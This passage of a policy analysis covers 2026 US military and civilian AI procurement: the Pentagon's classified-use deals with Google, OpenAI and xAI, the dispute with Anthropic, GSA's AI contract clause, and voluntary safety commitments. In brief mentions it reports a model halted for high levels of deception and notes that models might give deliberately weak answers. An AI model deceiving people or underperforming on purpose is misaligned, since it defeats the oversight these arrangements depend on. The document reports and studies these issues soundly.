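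Google signed its classified agreement on 27 April 2026, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed that it had amended its existing contract. The Information, a technology news site, reported the agreement's wording, and The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary of that report. Reuters could not verify the report, so its details are less certain than the clauses OpenAI published.

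Under the reported text, Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States. The same sentence applies to autonomous weapons, and to picking their targets, when there is no "appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

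The first part is worded more broadly than OpenAI's weapons clause, because it mentions target selection and does not depend on another rule requiring human control. But "not intended for" is weak wording, because it describes a purpose, and contract lawyers usually write "shall not" to create a duty. The phrase about appropriate oversight may also apply to surveillance, in which case the sentence would not even discourage properly supervised mass surveillance.

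Suppose an analyst asks Google's Gemini model to pick targets from drone video and send them straight to a weapon, and a filter blocks the request. The Pentagon can ask Google to change the filter, and Google has to help. If Google objects that nobody is reviewing the targets, the Pentagon can reply that its officials consider the oversight appropriate and that Google has no veto. Google could still object to an unlawful use, but it would have to find out about the use and show that it was unlawful. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its filters.

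Lawyers who compared the two contracts reached a similar view. Charlie Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's did not. He cautioned that the public has seen only a small part of OpenAI's contract and that other clauses may undermine the guarantee. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was harsher. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes him calling the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

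Defending the deal, a Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) that the company's work was in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. Google also told Axios that it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If the Pentagon shares that consensus, weak contract wording does little harm. But a limit is most useful when the customer later changes its mind, and Google would then have very little to rely on.

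Google has kept some limits. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build drone swarms that follow voice commands, Tom's Hardware reports. It can still decide which weapons its own engineers help build, but under the reported terms it has much less say over what others build with Gemini.

Google's employees also had less influence than in 2018. Close to 600 signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand, but management went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise. Management could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed. The protesters could therefore hope only to keep Google from taking part, not to delay the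 military's access to a capability as they could in 2018.

### What it costs a company to refuse

The Pentagon's money gave it surprisingly little power over Anthropic. The 2025 award from the CDAO was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year on average. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning a year of sales at the current rate, was about $14 billion in February 2026. The contract was therefore worth at most 0.7% of the company's sales:

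$100 million ÷ $14,000 million ≈ 0.7%

A fast-growing company could replace that much revenue in weeks. If Hegseth had threatened only to cancel the contract, Anthropic would have had little financial reason to give way.

The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was far larger. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures as a whole would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A loss of $3 billion, for illustration, would be about 21% of $14 billion and 30 times the yearly value of the Pentagon contract. A threat of this size is frightening even if it probably won't be carried out, because a 1 in 30 chance of losing $3 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100 million.

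The estimate is Anthropic's own, and a company seeking an injunction has a reason to describe its losses as large. But even if the true figure were $500 million, it would still be five times the yearly value of the contract.

Most of this leverage came from uncertainty about what other companies could still do with Claude. Hegseth's post would have affected a large part of American business, but the designation that survived in the D.C. Circuit applies only to Pentagon work. The government can therefore still lawfully threaten a company that refuses the standard with much more than a cancelled contract, though with less than Hegseth threatened in his post.

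Google, Microsoft and Amazon have even more to lose in absolute terms, because they sell the government far more than AI models. Nolan notes that Google can defend its deal by arguing that refusing the language would carry serious legal and business risks. When Google signed, it could see what had happened to Anthropic eight weeks earlier.

OpenAI accepted the standard, and lost ChatGPT users and at least one senior employee over its deal. Anthropic refused it, but the rest of the government did not stay closed to the company for long. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an agreement of 27 October with the General Services Administration that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude. Anthropic says that about 500 government organisations in the US use its models, and that weekly users of its government product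 have increased about eightfold since February. Nobody has independently verified these figures.

Anthropic also estimates that the discount deal could save the government $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from the 40% discount, the government would pay about $1.5 billion, over a period that Business Today does not give. A fraction of that would exceed the Pentagon award. Refusing led to legal fees, lost military work and worried customers for Anthropic, but by the autumn of 2026 it was clear that the company could survive the damage.

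### What willing rivals change

Anthropic had a strong position when the dispute began because Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. In February a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified systems, where their developers had already lifted their ordinary safeguards.

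xAI was the first to weaken that position. By 19 February it had told the Pentagon that it accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, according to Axios' source. Musk had long attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" over their approach to safety. Warren cites a press report of 23 February that xAI had reached a deal to put Grok on classified systems. Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum the next day, and OpenAI signed on the day it expired.

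A simple calculation shows why this mattered. The Pentagon should accept a vendor's limit if the limit costs it less than switching to somebody else would. Let *v* be the value of the vendor's model to the Pentagon, *r* the value of the best rival model without the limit, and *s* the cost of switching. The largest cost the Pentagon should tolerate from the limit is then:

*v* − *r* + *s*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude is worth 100 units to the Pentagon. With no rival, *r* and *s* are both zero, and the Pentagon should accept any limit that reduces that value by less than 100. If a willing rival then offers a model worth 80, and the switching cost is 30, the most Anthropic can ask for falls to 50, even though Claude is still worth 100.

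Anthropic's bargaining position weakens after the Pentagon switches. Suppose the rival's model has improved to 95 and moving back to Claude would cost 10. The switching cost now counts against Anthropic, so the Pentagon's gain from returning is 100 − 95 − 10 = −5. The Pentagon would not return even if Anthropic dropped both of its limits, unless Claude became considerably better than the alternatives or Anthropic offered something else.

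The Pentagon also cared about precedent when it bargained with Anthropic. If it gave Anthropic a limit, the other three developers could demand the same. One person told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for the other negotiations. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials later hoped the May deals with other companies would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

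### Whether several suppliers free the military from vendors' terms

Michael said it was a mistake, even apart from the dispute, for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because any developer can fall behind (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) says that when the military uses several models at once, each company finds it harder to enforce its own policy, and the limits that count are those in the government's contracts and network rules.

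The events of 2026 partly bear this out. In September, Michael said that the work run through Palantir's Maven system, which helps commanders find and strike targets, had moved to other models "months ago". He said that users there liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had reason to speak well of the replacements. Still, the military moved most of its classified work off a model it had used in two recent operations.

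It took more than six months, though, and overran the Pentagon's own deadline. Giving people a working tool also took much longer than signing a contract. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, but its users did not get Grok and ChatGPT alongside Gemini until 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). One official told Vincent that he pays for Claude at home, where he can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. He blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or use the AI inside his inbox. Adding another supplier's model would not by itself provide those features.

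A larger problem is that the suppliers might all want the same limit. Having several suppliers lets the Pentagon avoid a term that only one of them insists on, but not one that they all insist on. It also doesn't help if one model is so much better than the others that no substitute exists. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos despite the ban suggests that Mythos is already such a model.

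Having more suppliers can also mean having more sets of terms. OpenAI's filters, Google's "should not" clause and whatever xAI agreed to may differ, and someone has to know which rules apply to each request. The Pentagon can send a refused request to another model, which makes each refusal less important. But its users first have to recognize the refusal, or tell a deliberately weak answer from one that is simply poor.

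Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former Pentagon adviser, gave a better reason for using a variety of models, one that does not depend on getting around any company's usage policy. She told DefenseScoop that users who can compare several models' answers learn that the systems behave differently, and so might be less likely to trust a machine too readily.

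### Designing systems so that models can be replaced

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose addressing dependence on suppliers through the design of military systems. They define "decision sovereignty" as the state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets a task, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it records, and who approves the final action. A military can keep a person in charge of every decision and still lack this control if a supplier determines which options that person sees.

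In their design, a commercial model does only the analysis. A request would pass through the system as follows:

1. The system records where the data came from and how reliable it is.
2. One or more models analyse the data and return results in a common format, so that later steps do not depend on any one company's product.
3. Software that the state owns chooses between models and switches to a fallback if one is unavailable.
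4. The state's own rules determine whether the result is admissible and whether a person must review it.
5. An authorised person decides whether to act.
6. The system logs the model, its version and the human decisions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened and engineers can return to an earlier version.

Wei and Shu propose that buyers test, before they sign, whether the mission can continue if a supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. The Pentagon would have failed or nearly failed this test in February 2026.

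The common format in step 2 is sensible, and software engineers do something similar to avoid depending on one cloud provider. But it makes models look more interchangeable than they are. Two models can return output in the same format and make quite different mistakes, so the military would have to test the whole system again after each change. State-owned software also cannot remove a refusal that a developer has trained into a model, so it can only pass the request to a model that does not refuse. Wei and Shu did not build or test the design, and they base it on their own framework, whose workings they keep secret.

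The proposal does not fully suit either side of the Anthropic dispute. It takes control of refusals away from suppliers, as the Pentagon wants, but it also requires a human decision between a model's output and any use of force. That requirement would meet most of Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, as long as the state kept it. However, the military would own the software, so it could change the rule without asking anyone, and a supplier would have no contract term to invoke.

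### Whether competition pushes terms down to the legal minimum

The agreements for classified work appeared in quick succession, but the timing alone does not show that each company conceded more than the last.

| Agreement | Reported standard | Publicly known limits | Control of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February | "All lawful use" | None | Not known |
| OpenAI, 27 February | "All lawful purposes" | Clauses on surveillance and weapons, and a stronger surveillance sentence that it announced in March | OpenAI claims "full discretion" |
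| Google, 27 April | "Any lawful government purpose" | A statement that certain uses "should not" happen, with no veto | Google must help to adjust them on request |
| The other five companies, 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | None | Not known |

Google's agreement fits that reading. Google has a history of refusing military work, yet two months after the most prominent refusal in the industry, it accepted weaker terms than its main rival, OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

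The rest of the table fits less well. xAI came first and apparently asked for nothing, so OpenAI's later clauses were an improvement. OpenAI announced stronger wording after customers and staff objected. Companies compete for users and engineers as well as military contracts, and that competition can strengthen the terms when people are paying attention. People paid far less attention to Google, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about the protest letter.

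A single large buyer set the standard, rather than competition among developers. Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language on 9 January, before any of these companies had agreed to it for classified work. The order was credible because xAI and OpenAI were willing to accept the term. If all four developers had refused the same two uses in February, the Pentagon would have had to compromise, go without frontier models on its classified networks or try to compel one of them. The developers could not easily have arranged this, because competitors who agree on what they will refuse to sell may break antitrust law.

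Google reportedly went further than permitting every lawful use by agreeing to loosen its filters when the Pentagon asks, which no general law requires. It thus gave up a technical limit as well as a legal one. A contract that only permits every lawful use still leaves the developer free to train its model to refuse some of them, as OpenAI says its own contract does. Google may be safer from exclusion as a result, since the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 treats a trained refusal as a possible supply chain risk, and the Pentagon has less reason to object to a company that must adjust its filters on request.

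## Conditions that every seller to a civilian agency must accept

The Pentagon made a separate agreement with each of the eight companies on its classified networks. Civilian agencies, by contrast, often order commercial products through the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA). A clause that GSA adds to the Schedule goes to every seller the clause covers, including those that already have contracts. Ramsden and Loring (2026) expected Schedule contractors to get 60 days to accept GSA's new AI clause once the agency adopted it.

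A seller rarely gets a private exception to such a clause, but it can comment on the draft. A successful objection improves the terms for all sellers, including competitors that did nothing, so trade associations do much of the arguing. Outsiders can also read each version of the text, which they can't do with most of the Pentagon's AI contracts.

### The budget office's memoranda

The GSA clause builds on three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memoranda are instructions to agencies, so a seller has to follow their requirements only once an agency puts them into a contract.

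M-25-21, of April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. It calls a use "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. If officials stop someone's disability payments mainly because a model flagged the claim as fraudulent, the use would almost certainly qualify. For high-impact uses an agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
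- write an impact assessment;
- monitor the system afterwards;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight;
- offer affected people a remedy or an appeal;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and the memorandum requires them to stop using any system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice by giving written reasons, much as the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive that department's own AI rules. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

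M-25-22, issued with M-25-21, covers how agencies buy AI. Agencies must prevent vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and favour American AI. For a high-impact use, the contract must also let the agency meet its duties under M-25-21, because the agency needs information from the vendor to assess the model.

The third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, followed a July executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The memorandum imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Its two "unbiased AI principles" require a model to be truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. An agency can test truthfulness, at least on questions with known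 answers, but neutrality is much harder to test because people disagree about which answers are neutral. A vendor therefore cannot be sure in advance that its model will pass.

### The draft of March 2026

GSA released its draft clause on 6 March 2026, a week after the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connected the draft to the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The licence looks more like a response to Anthropic, but the dispute can't explain the whole draft, since the neutrality rules came from M-26-04, which gave agencies until 11 March to update their procedures.

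GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required the contractor to grant an irrevocable licence to use its system "for any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted. The next rule went further than Hegseth's "any lawful use" language by providing that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces.

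Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* explains that the rule would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is answering and go beyond what the law requires. A developer would therefore have had to switch off such a filter but could have kept refusals trained into the model. This would have given developers an incentive to build their limits into the model through training. In September the D.C. Circuit treated that kind of training as grounds for excluding Anthropic.

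The clause overrode any vendor policy or commercial agreement that conflicted with it. It also made the contractor responsible for the model's developer, even if the developer had no contract with the government. A reseller could therefore have breached its contract because of a filter it did not control.

The government would own everything its staff put into the system and everything the system produced. Vendors could not use this data to train or improve models. They would also have to follow "eyes off" procedures, under which their employees could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This restriction is sensible for tax or medical records, but it makes misuse harder for a developer to detect, because a person often has to read the conversation to tell whether a filter's alert points to real misuse.

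The draft allowed only American AI systems and prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Modern AI products usually contain open-source software written by people in many countries, so few vendors could have complied with the ban if it were read literally.

The draft also included some safety commitments. A contractor would have had to report security incidents within 72 hours, and any change that materially "decreases safety guardrails" within seven days of identifying it. It would also have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. The government could have tested the system at any time, without showing the vendor the questions, and suspended it until the vendor fixed any problems. If an agency ended a contract because a model violated the neutrality principles, the vendor would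 have had to pay the reasonable costs of removing the model.

Under the last paragraph, an agency and a contractor could agree to revise the sections on licences and data for a particular order, and one of those sections contained the rule on refusals. A developer with a product an agency badly wanted might therefore have restored its own limits. But it would have had to persuade each agency separately, starting from a text that strongly favoured the government.

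### What the objections changed

GSA published the March draft through the Schedule's own update process, which gave sellers little time to respond. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that this was not the usual rulemaking with public notice and comment. After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reported.

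The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) and quoted the irrevocable licence. The software trade group BSA objected that most of the duties concerned things that only a model's original developer controls, so a company that builds a product on somebody else's model could not carry them out.

GSA published a second draft on 17 June, this time in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The draft dropped the ban on policy-based refusals, as Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the new licence as "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. GSA also replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to "maximize"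 the use of American models.

After the licence was narrowed, sellers concentrated on the supply chain. The June draft sorted AI companies into four roles, such as developer or system operator, and gave each role its own duties. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned that these duties would reach companies that were not party to the government's contract.

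The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish their models for anyone to download and may never have heard of a contractor that uses them. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes an Nvidia executive as writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

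GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final clause on 28 September. It largely adopted Nvidia's principle, so the duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the final text with the June draft. The main terms changed as follows:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
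|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data | When the model is a "material feature" of the purchase and handles government data directly |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract or order | No reported change from June |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden, though the vendor need not retrain the model | No ban | No reported return of the ban |
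| Conflict with vendor's policies | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Foreign technology | Forbidden, including components | Vendors must maximise use of US models | Vendors must maximise use of US models |
| Neutrality | No "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No "ideological dogmas" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
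| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The final clause still favours the government on some points. The government gained the right to suspend a model without alleging a fault. It also kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", although the neutrality principles have mostly been removed, so a vendor can fail a test on a standard that its contract no longer defines. The vendor's financial risk is smaller, though. If an agency terminates for cause, the vendor's share of the removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order, which is $500,000 on a $2 million order.

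The government relies on contractors to report most breaches themselves. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says a contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of learning of a material violation. A contractor can rely partly on its suppliers' written statements to show that they comply. But according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the underlying model, so BSA's complaint is still partly valid.

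The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reported that GSA planned to put it into the Schedule on 6 November. The clause is legally a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. GSA has promised formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, but gave no date for it when it issued the clause.

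GSA attached the clause to an existing memorandum, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). Koses wrote the original version in January to carry out that order, which tells agencies to minimise their procurement regulations. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) found that some earlier commenters were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

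Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon for three months without getting an exception to "all lawful uses", while sellers to civilian agencies got the equivalent licence removed for everyone in about 15 weeks. The sellers had the advantage of objecting together. Antitrust law lets competitors lobby the government jointly even where it would stop them from jointly refusing to sell. GSA also had less reason than the Pentagon to insist on the licence, since an agency that buys software for paperwork seldom needs to use it for every lawful purpose. Its concession was also limited, because an agency can still describe the work in its order very broadly.

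### A ban on monitoring people without their consent

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits buys a language model through a reseller. It wants the model to read claimants' public social media posts and flag anyone who seems healthier than they claim. Assume this is lawful. The developer's usage policy, like Anthropic's standard terms, forbids customers to monitor people without their consent. The developer also runs a filter that blocks such requests and has trained the model to refuse them.

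Under the March draft, the written ban has no effect. Catching fraud is a lawful government purpose, so the licence permits the monitoring, and the clause overrides the policy. The developer also has to switch off the filter, or the reseller is in breach. Only the trained refusal can remain, because the draft does not require retraining, but the agency could call the refusal a performance problem and suspend the model until someone fixed it. The whole ban would remain in force only if the agency agreed to revise the licence for this order.

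Under the June draft, whether the agency may use the model to monitor claimants' posts depends on what it ordered. If the order is for drafting letters to claimants, the licence does not cover reading their posts, so the agency may not use the model for that even if the developer has no policy on monitoring. If the order is for "detecting fraud from public sources", the licence covers the monitoring and again overrides the developer's written ban.

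The developer has a better chance of keeping its filter under the second draft, from June, than under the March draft. The June draft does not forbid refusals, and it licenses only the model's "commercially available features" and functions. The developer can argue that the agency has not bought this kind of monitoring because the developer does not sell it to anyone. The agency can make the strong reply that the reseller accepted an order that named the task. That probably obliges the reseller to find another model, but does not oblige the developer to change its filter. A careful reseller would refuse the order or get an exclusion written into it before signing.

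The final clause probably gives the same result. Mondaq lists three changes to the intellectual property rules since June, and none of them is to the licence. Wiley notes that the clause also prevails over terms of service and "click-wrap" (conditions a user accepts by clicking a button), so the developer cannot restore its ban by adding it to the login page. If the agency objects to the filter, it can suspend the model without giving a reason.

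A developer that wants to keep a usage limit in civilian work therefore has to get it into the description of the work, because its general policy won't protect the limit. It also has to trust the agency to stay within that description, because the data rules leave the developer few ways to check. The final clause has a term, "government usage context", for records that reveal how the government works, which would probably include a log showing that an agency was looking up claimants by name.

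If the agency in this example stopped payments mainly because of the model's flags, M-25-21 would require the agency itself to test the system, keep human oversight and let claimants appeal. These duties protect claimants from a wrong decision, but they do not stop the agency from reading the posts.

### California's order

California has used its purchasing power to ask for more restrictions. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that told state agencies to develop new certifications for AI vendors. A company that wants to sell to the state would attest to its safeguards and explain them. The subjects include illegal content, such as sexual images of children, as well as harmful bias and violations of civil rights. (California's law on frontier developers is separate and applies whether or not a company sells to the state.)

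The order gave the agencies 120 days, until late July, to recommend the certifications. It is unclear how much progress they have made since then in putting the certifications into contracts. That step matters most because the order instructs state officials, and a vendor has nothing to sign until those officials write the certification into a purchase contract.

An attestation is also a fairly mild demand. The vendor describes safeguards it chose itself, so unless the state sets a minimum, a company with weak safeguards can answer truthfully and still qualify. But the state could hold a vendor to its answers, since a false statement made to win a contract can have legal consequences.

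The March version of the federal clause could have caused trouble for a company that sold to both California and the federal government. California wants to see a vendor's safeguards, while GSA wanted to forbid refusals that came from the vendor's own policies. The clause would have allowed a filter against sexual images of children, because the law requires vendors to keep such material out, but it might have barred a filter against profiling people by religion if the profiling was lawful and the filter was the vendor's own choice.

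The March draft also required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with any "non-U.S. federal government" framework. The phrase most likely means foreign governments, but it could also mean any government other than the federal one, in which case contractors would have to disclose changes made for California. The final clause removes most of the conflict, because it has no reported ban on refusals and MeriTalk describes its disclosure duty as covering foreign governments.

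### Whether agencies follow their own rules

Agencies largely check their own compliance with M-25-21. An agency decides whether a use is high-impact, its staff write the impact assessment, and its chief AI officer grants any waiver. To check compliance, outsiders depend mostly on the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish.

The Government Accountability Office checked an earlier set of those inventories in a December 2023 audit. It reviewed 23 large agencies, and 20 of them reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories, such as not recording whether a system was in development or already running.

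The audit came before the current rules, and it examined record-keeping, not safeguards. Agencies have also had time to improve. But M-25-21 requires agencies to test systems before deployment, and an agency that has not recorded whether a system is running will struggle to show that it did so.

Monitoring after deployment may be another weak point. It was on some of the Pentagon projects that the same office surveyed in 2026, although those came under the Pentagon's own tenets. Agencies can easily neglect monitoring because it starts after the purchase is over and the system seems to work. The March draft of GSA's clause would have required vendors to provide the information an agency needs for its impact assessment, but the agency would still have had to write the assessment and act on it.

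## Promises made without a purchase

Since 2023, US officials have obtained several sets of promises without a purchase from AI developers, nearly all of them safety commitments. If a developer breaks a promise it made at the White House, the government has no order to cancel, unlike when a seller breaks GSA's clause.

| | Signatories | Main promises | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
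| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, then nine more by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks, report publicly | Nobody in particular | Reputation, and possibly a case for deceptive practices |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies from several continents | Publish a safety framework, and hold back a model whose risks are too high | Mostly the company itself | Reputation |
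| Testing agreements with CAISI, from August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 | Give the government access to models before and after release | CAISI and other agencies test the models | No announced penalty |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company chooses | No penalty in the text |

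### The commitments of 2023

President Biden announced the first set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said the companies would test their systems, assess the risks and publish the results. They would also guard their models against cyber threats, label AI-generated content and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

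The administration had some leverage because it announced the commitments together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. A company that signed could hope to influence the rules that followed. Biden issued the order, which had legal force, that October, and Trump later rescinded it. The commitments had no legal force, but nobody withdrew them.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company a year behind its competitors could therefore release a new model that matched GPT-4 without the promises applying to it. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed most of this gap.

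The journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Whether the companies kept their word

The most thorough check came from academics two years later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the commitment to protect model weights, which a thief could use to run the model, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

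A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI came first with 25 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, and Apple came last with four. The weakest areas were:

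- **Protecting model weights.** Eleven companies got no points at all, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats.
- **Rewards for outsiders who report flaws.** The average was 34.4%, although a company has every reason to advertise a reward it wants people to claim.
- **Sharing non-public information with the government.** Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, because of their testing agreements.

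The paper gives two averages for protecting weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. If the other results are correct, the lower one must be right. The 16 companies could each earn one point on each of three indicators, for a total of 48. Eleven companies earned none, and none of the other five earned all three, so the total was at most 10 points, or 20.8%. If three of those five earned two points and two earned one, the total would be 8 points, or 16.7%.

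A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may keep its security measures secret because they protect something valuable. High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate audio or images, so they got their points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

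The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. They also cannot show whether signing changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments were closer to how it already worked. If so, some of what the White House obtained in 2023 was a commitment to things the leading developers were already doing.

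The proposed remedy would take little effort. Each company would publish a report six months after signing, listing what it had done about each commitment and, ideally, which of those steps it would not have taken otherwise.

### Seoul and the pledge to pause

The next promises came in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Sixteen companies, including American, Chinese and Emirati developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

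As written, this is the most demanding promise in the series, since a company could have to give up a product to keep it. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no outsider has the authority to declare that a model has crossed one.

Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. (Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day, but he was demanding wider use of Claude, which the pledge did not concern.)

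The case for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if others carry on, because the dangerous model still arrives at about the same time, from a developer that may be less careful. But the leading developers are usually close together, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead may almost never apply. If every company reasons this way, none will pause, even when all would prefer to.

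Companies sometimes hold models back without having pledged to. Sanger (2026) reported in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that OpenAI stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after the model showed high levels of what the company calls deception. With a pledge, outsiders know in advance when a company should stop and can complain if it does not.

### How a pre-release testing agreement works

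Biden's 2023 order led to a US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. The institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and renegotiated both agreements to suit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

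NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, gives the outline of how the tests work:

1. A developer gives CAISI access to a model before the public gets it, often with the safeguards reduced or removed.
2. Evaluators from CAISI and other agencies test what the model can do that matters for national security. They can do this in classified settings.
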